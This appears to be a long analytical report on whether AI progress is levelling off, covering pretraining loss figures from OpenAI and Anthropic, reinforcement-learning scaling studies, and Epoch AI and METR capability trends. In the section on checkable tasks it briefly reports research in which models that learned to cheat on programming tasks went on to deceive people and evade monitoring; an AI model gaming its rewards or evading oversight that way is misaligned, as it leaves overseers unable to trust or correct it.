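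The other argument for a limit is about money, and diminishing returns make it stronger. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million. Under the more favourable of the scaling laws in the previous section, halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times as much computing power, which would cost about $14 billion. The next halving would cost about $1.4 trillion. No company could pay that, so unless computing became cheaper or training more efficient, pretraining would stop improving for lack of money long before it reached any theoretical limit.

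The Stanford AI100 panel gave both arguments in its report of 10 November 2026. In Constantin's account, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that it is now short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much. The panel also finds that spending on data centres and chips has surpassed earlier investment booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water, while AI is "not yet paying its way". Local opposition may raise costs further. In early November, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

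The panel did not conclude that AI would stop improving. It expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and the part on pretraining was out of date after twelve days.

### What OpenAI disclosed

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a program that guesses the next fragment well needs to store very little to reconstruct the data. Pachocki therefore proposed log-perplexity as a shared safety measure for the industry, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

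OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed set of code held out from training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next fragment |
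|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model with the mathematics results | – | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric average that follows from the log-perplexity. The small differences accumulate over a long text. If GPT-4 could compress a file of OpenAI's code to 100 kilobytes, the model at 0.76 could compress it to about 84.

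GPT-4.5 shows how badly a fitted floor on loss can mislead. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much computing as GPT-4's. Its log-perplexity was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. On the more favourable scaling law, ten times the computing removes about 30% of the reducible loss, so GPT-4's reducible loss would have been about 0.11 and the floor would be close to 0.80. OpenAI's models went below that level within two years, although a forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have concluded that no amount of computing would get them there. The figure of 0.80 is only rough, because the exponent in this calculation came from ordinary text rather than OpenAI's code.

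*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the whole series, appeared two days after the disclosure. It fitted two joined straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models, but left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

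That is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining no longer improves models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka says the figures confirm that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring while reinforcement learning received the attention. "Never" is too strong for OpenAI, whose curve was nearly flat for most of three years. Raschka is right to also ask for the same chart with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis, because a plot against time cannot show whether OpenAI got more out of each unit of computing or simply used much more of it.

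Pachocki made his own testable forecast, which is that further "transformative capabilities" will arrive when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate of improvement since February 2026, a company would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. He also thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027.

### How far to trust the acceleration

The figures come from one company and one test set, and only a few of the 13 models are recent enough to determine the second slope. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that the acceleration could be between four and ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend. Every estimate in that range implies a change of slope, but the estimate of seven times is not precise.

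There are other doubts about the test set, which consists of code from OpenAI's own codebase. A base model trained on a larger share of code could score better on it without improving as much on law or medicine. OpenAI admits that the set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern on Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks this is possible but doubts it.

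Mowshowitz also raises a problem with the way models divide text into fragments, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method cuts the same file into 5% fewer fragments, each is slightly longer and harder to guess, so the average penalty per fragment rises even when the model predicts the file equally well. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, models may have improved more during the flat period than the figures show. The change would not explain a break in February 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o came out.

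Even if the acceleration is real, it may reflect OpenAI catching up rather than a general speeding-up of research. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. On this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements at once and then quickly train several larger models. It also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date matches the break in METR's chart.

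Anthropic's data offer a partial test of this explanation. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat.

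This is good evidence that pretraining did not stop paying off across the industry in 2023–2025. If it had, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. It also suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration comes in large part from its slow start, and that the new slope is a poor guide to the whole industry. However, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the loss of an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 was sharply lower again. One model is too few to establish a trend, but it adds to the evidence against a plateau.

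If base models suddenly began improving several times as fast, the capability indices should show a similar break, but neither Epoch AI's nor METR's own does, and METR has only partly explained why. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesised that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written working, and that this can raise test scores while the base model barely changes. OpenAI's balance between improving the base model and improving the use of additional output may have shifted over time. If the researchers are right, a steeper fall in the loss does not by itself mean that overall capability is rising faster than before.

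Kaplan also objects to using loss as the main measure of progress, because large-scale reinforcement learning brought Anthropic big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. A company can also change its loss by altering how it sets up training or formats the test, as oaoage reports from the same article. These are reasons to be careful with small differences, but they do little to support the claim that pretraining is finished, since loss has fallen substantially at both companies.

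### Does costly computing lead to a plateau?

Kaplan also makes a claim that affects the argument about money, writing that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that figure had typically been too high.

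Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread on the disclosure, most Claude models of 2026 would therefore have used less than five times as much computing as GPT-4, and that figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the strongest models, those of the Mythos and Fable class, may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models. Even so, a fivefold increase over three years is far less growth in computing than many AI forecasts assumed.

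Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "algorithmic progress" as any reduction in the computing needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data, so the name is slightly misleading. Almost all the evidence suggests that the computing needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but changing some doubtful statistical assumptions can shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han's two improvements combine to a gain of about 44 times over six years, or only 1.9 times a year, perhaps because their models were so small.

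Kaplan's statement reverses an earlier finding. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied models from 2012 to 2023, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. It still concluded that growth in computing had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. Both statements could be true of their own periods. The period the paper studied ends just as developers had finished moving from cheap experimental models to very expensive ones, and no company could repeat that increase in spending many times.

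Efficiency gains can keep models improving even if developers can't go on paying for much more computing. The argument that rising costs will cause a plateau wrongly assumes that better models always need much more computing. The developer of the model above needs a hundred times more computing to halve the reducible loss. If efficiency triples each year, the developer would reach the equivalent of that increase in about four years without ever raising the training budget again. At Patel and Han's 1.9-fold a year, it would take about seven. If efficiency tripled and the developer's computing power also grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, it would take two years. If growth in computing then stopped, the time between halvings would double, which would be a serious slowdown but not a plateau.

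This reply treats computing and efficiency as independent, and they probably aren't. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take computing power, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the biggest efficiency gains of the past decade appear mainly at large scale. Patel and Han likewise argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they keep training from breaking down on huge clusters of chips, which makes larger amounts of computing usable. If spending on computing stopped growing, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too. No source reliably estimates how much more slowly, so it is unclear whether the cost argument implies a mild slowdown or a near halt.

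Kaplan's point is a weaker objection to the data argument than to the cost argument, because researchers count better text as part of algorithmic progress. If Patel and Han's results for small models hold more generally, it has been the larger part. A company can respond to expensive chips by training more efficiently, but this becomes harder if efficiency has come mainly from better text and good new text is running out. The crucial question is then whether synthetic text can replace it. Patel and Han did not test this, but say they have no active reason to think it will fail.

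## Do gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning level off?

OpenAI's base models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its products improved a great deal. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining and the switch to reasoning models. Someone who accepts that pretraining still improves models can therefore argue that AI progress will level off anyway, because these newer methods have limits too.

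### How a model learns from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually starts from problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. In the earlier example of four right answers in sixteen, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including any steps that did nothing useful.

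If all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen succeed, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing. A model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and a fixed collection of problems becomes less useful as the model masters it.

Models also learn slowly through reinforcement learning. A model may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) while working through a problem and receive a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining does.

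Reinforcement learning teaches a model better methods and also how to use long working. The model learns to check a result, notice a mistake and try another approach, so extra computing at answer time improves accuracy. OpenAI published a chart of this effect when it announced o1. Ord reads it as showing that 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. He finds similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for OpenAI's models on a set of abstract puzzles, though scores for some combinations of model and test flatten out below 80%. Users can also use extra computing by running a model many times and taking the most common answer, or the best one if they can recognise it.

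### Better scores at the same log-perplexity

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI compared models that differ in how much they gained after pretraining. oaoage tabulates the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The scores come from AECI, which *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes as Anthropic's internal index. The scores here are close to those on the public index, where Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

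GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3, released eleven months later, scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very expensive attempt at a larger base model, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. This is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also writes out much longer reasoning and its developers may have trained it on example solutions too. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls reinforcement learning "probably the main driver" at the frontier, with some doubt for the same reason. Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, which came before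 Anthropic's first reasoning model, also differ by three points at nearly the same loss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, from November 2026, makes a broader comparison. It covers 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can measure the base model's log-perplexity directly. Ivanov measured it on text written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in how the models split text into fragments. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity.

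The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Between two models with equal log-perplexity, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the index rose 52% as fast at fixed log-perplexity as it did overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web text and other material, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's figures are misleading because they come from code.

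Release date stands in for every improvement except those in the base model's predictions. That includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any special preparation for popular benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude. One reason for doubt is that developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which the company with the strongest model can't do. The estimate also can't reveal a slowdown, because Ivanov fitted a single straight line to 18 months of releases.

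### S-curves in reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. The results fitted an S-curve:

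R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A is the asymptote, the success rate the run would approach if it went on forever.

Suppose R₀ is 0.35, A is 0.61, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is 48% after 2,000 hours, 56% after 4,000, 59.5% after 8,000 and 60.6% after 16,000. The last doubling takes 8,000 more hours and raises the success rate by about one percentage point. The test's maximum score can't explain this flattening, because more than a third of attempts still fail where the curve levels off.

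Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, continued the run to 100,000, and found that the later results closely followed the forecast. So a run of this kind does have a ceiling, and its developers can estimate it before the run gets there.

But the researchers say the formula applies to a "fixed model and training data", and they raised the ceiling several times. The programs that generate answers and those that update the model compute slightly different probabilities. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) instead of 14,000. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the small one's results with a sixth of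 the computing. Several of these changes slowed progress at first, so a developer who judged them by short runs would have rejected them.

A ceiling on one training recipe therefore doesn't imply a ceiling on the method. But continued progress requires better recipes, harder problems or stronger base models, and some of these may be in limited supply. When Khatri and colleagues removed improvements from their finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved. The improvements seem to overlap, so more tuning of the same sort may bring less than the first round did. Their runs also reused one set of about 53,000 problems, so it's unclear how far fresh problems would have raised the ceiling.

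Later work casts doubt on how often developers reach the flat part. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a line that rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The researchers also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas closely approximate the same learning process over a limited range. Fitting an S-curve to the early part of a run gives an estimate of the ceiling whether or not the data contain one. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady, straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

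### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Yue and colleagues raised a different possibility, that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. It will usually fail on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Reinforcement learning might raise its chance on one problem to 80% and lower the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt then rises from 2% to 40%, even though the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

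Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for its correct answers to the hardest problems in one collection, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one sound solution. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve.

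If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, the base model sets a ceiling on its gains. But the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested were still far below that ceiling. For all six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's success rate on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate with 256 attempts. A better base model would also raise the ceiling, so their result, even read strictly, doesn't imply an early plateau.

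The strict reading has not held up as a general rule. Cheng and colleagues trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems and found that the range of problems the models could solve shrank on some tests and grew on others. On AIME 2024 it shrank for their Qwen model, as Yue's team would expect. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

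They also compared how the model solved 240 questions before and after training. After training, it used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search. A strategy missing from 16 attempts might still turn up in the next thousand, so this doesn't prove that training created new strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove that making rare strategies more common can, by itself, widen the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts.

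For long tasks, the distinction mostly stops mattering in practice, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Raising an agent's success per step from 50% to 98% takes a 50-step task from about one success in a quadrillion attempts to more than one in three. Even if the ability was in the base model all along, nobody could have got it out by trying repeatedly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of answer-time computing made possible before. Yue and colleagues named interaction over many steps and larger training runs as ways past the limits they had found.

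### What longer answers cost

Ord accepts that the gains were real but argues that repeating them is coming to require too much computing. In the same o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in answer-time computing, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much. The training curve for o3 fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

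Companies could afford such increases because they initially used very little computing for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much computing on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget, the combined cost rises by about 9%. Once the two budgets are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the combined cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached equal spending in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before this cheap growth ended.

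That would leave longer answers as the main way to improve performance with more computing, and users pay for those every time. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but needed roughly 30 times as much computing per answer for most of their headline results. A company can spread the cost of training over a billion users, but not the cost of each answer.

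Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (word fragments) in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, which would cancel a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer within two to three years.

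This weakens Ord's argument but doesn't refute it. The falling prices come partly from better models, so they aren't independent evidence that models will keep improving. Epoch AI also concedes that small, cheap models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than they are. The best performance available today is also still expensive.

Epoch AI's other objection is harder to answer. Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts without absolute numbers, and better algorithms change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computing as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which is no longer true of OpenAI. If stronger base models raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, as the larger model did in Khatri's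 study, a company doesn't need a million times more of the same training to get its next gain.

### Why gains concentrate on checkable tasks

Each training step in Cheng's study used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so a standard run of 200 steps produced more than 1.6 million answers to mark. A program can mark that many, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need nearly 70 working years. Developers applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and code first because mathematics has known answers and code has tests. A legal opinion or a plan for a school can't be checked in these ways, so a model can learn from such work only through slower or less trustworthy marking.

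Skill gained from training on tasks with checkable answers transfers unevenly to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped with programming but not with everything else. Forecasts based on early training were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

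Even with an automatic check, training rewards only what the check measures. 极客慢生活 describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Automatic checks also matter when a trained model is answering questions. Generating a hundred attempts at a proof is useful if a program can pick out the correct one, but a person still has to judge drafts of a strategy.

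Epoch AI reports that developers have since extended reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code. But benchmarks, like reinforcement learning, generally need tasks that can be marked automatically. Gains from reinforcement learning could therefore level off in work that calls for judgement while the capability indices, which draw mostly on checkable tasks, continued to rise.

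## Are the overall capability trends slowing down?

No broad measure of AI capability showed a lasting slowdown by the end of 2026, and progress on most had sped up. The size and cause of the speed-up are much less clear, as is whether it extends beyond the checkable work that companies train their models on.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

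The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can match past data well and still forecast badly, so they judged the curves by their predictions. For the capability index, they used a method called expanding-window cross-validation. They first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of models released in the following six months. Then they added the next model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out.

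Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best forecasts for the capability index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions when it counted only major numbered releases from the three leading companies, and when it corrected for companies releasing models more often.

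Only two of the eight curves, the ones made of separate straight lines, could have represented a slowdown. The others were straight or could only bend upwards. That matters little for this result, because the line for reasoning models came out steeper. But anyone repeating the test to look for a plateau should add a curve that levels off.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work of this kind. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Even so, the result fits Epoch AI's caution that the other three measures lean heavily on easily checked work in programming and mathematics, and that progress on other work may not have sped up as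 much.

### The capability index since 2025

Epoch AI publishes a score for each model with a 90% interval. These are some of the models that set records:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145–149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151–155 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153–157 |
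| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156–161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, which put the previous record at 169, for GPT-6 Astra.

From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. A straight line through those records, extended to 9 November 2026, reaches about 168, so Fable 5.2 was about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. The intervals for recent leaders are also about six points wide, so a single score that far above the line could be partly luck. But luck is less likely because another company's model released the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is also at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*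 (Hong, 2026).

A short enough stretch of this series can look like a plateau. The best score rose by three points between April and October 2025, about half the usual rate, and the "peak AI" articles appeared in the middle of that period. The score rose by eleven points over the next six and a half months, then by less than one point between late April and early August 2026.

Even comparisons of whole years depend on the starting month. The best score rose by 20 points in the year to early August 2025 and by 12.5 points in the following year, which looks like a marked slowdown. But progress seems to accelerate markedly if the years end on 10 November, with a rise of 14 points in the year to that date in 2025 and 24 points in the year to that date in 2026. The fitted trend is more trustworthy than either comparison because it uses all the records, while each comparison uses only three.

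### METR's longer tasks

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models failed. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already seemed much too low. Cotra reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

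*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's updated results. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

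At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The long-run trend, which METR traced back to 2019, was one doubling every 196 days, or 3.6-fold a year. The new figures are at least consistent with the old ones. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and at the faster rate it would take about eleven months to double three times, to 40 hours.

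The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2024. This is weak evidence that progress has slowed, because METR used different tasks for the two estimates, and when it changed its tasks in January, the estimate fell by a similar amount, 20 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend could be affected by errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks. METR treats those times as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the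 growth rate stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have recruited more skilled people for its hardest tasks, and they would finish a given task faster than the people it timed on the easy ones. The recorded times for the longest tasks would then be too short, and METR would be understating recent growth. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

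A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value nearer 1.3 or 3.

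Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this removal. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was worded with less certainty, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

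Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check that doesn't depend on any of the hidden evidence. Anthropic's best model scored 126.5 in February 2024, 146.9 in September 2025 and 174 in November 2026. The score rose by about 13 points a year in the earlier period and 24 in the later one, or 1.9 times as fast. This is closer to the headline figure than one would expect from a calculation that uses only three models, one of which came out after METR had finished. Still, it suggests that the headline figure doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks.

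The same calculation for the best model from any company gives about 15 points a year and then 22, or 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate for all developers together was 1.4. It offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The public scores suggest that Anthropic was also partly catching up, as gw argued for OpenAI's pretraining. It was more than three points behind the leader in October 2025 and had the top score in November 2026. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to whether AI as a whole is levelling off.

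In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart to test whether one large jump could explain the speed-up. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model, from spring 2026, brought a one-off jump and the underlying slope became only 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR named hiring as a main cause of the speed-up, and that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump and is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause.

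### Does AI-assisted research run into diminishing returns?

METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI's help with the research, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If this guess is right, AI is helping to speed up its own progress. Naam had argued in September that this feedback is too weak to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

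The argument begins with diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further step takes more people, chips and experiments. Better AI supplies some of that extra effort, but this help may be necessary just to keep progress steady. Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger for progress to sustain itself without a growing supply of other inputs.

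A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that each unit of progress makes research easier by enough to yield r further units, which yield r² more, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and progress runs away. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would speed up progress by only 11 to 25%.

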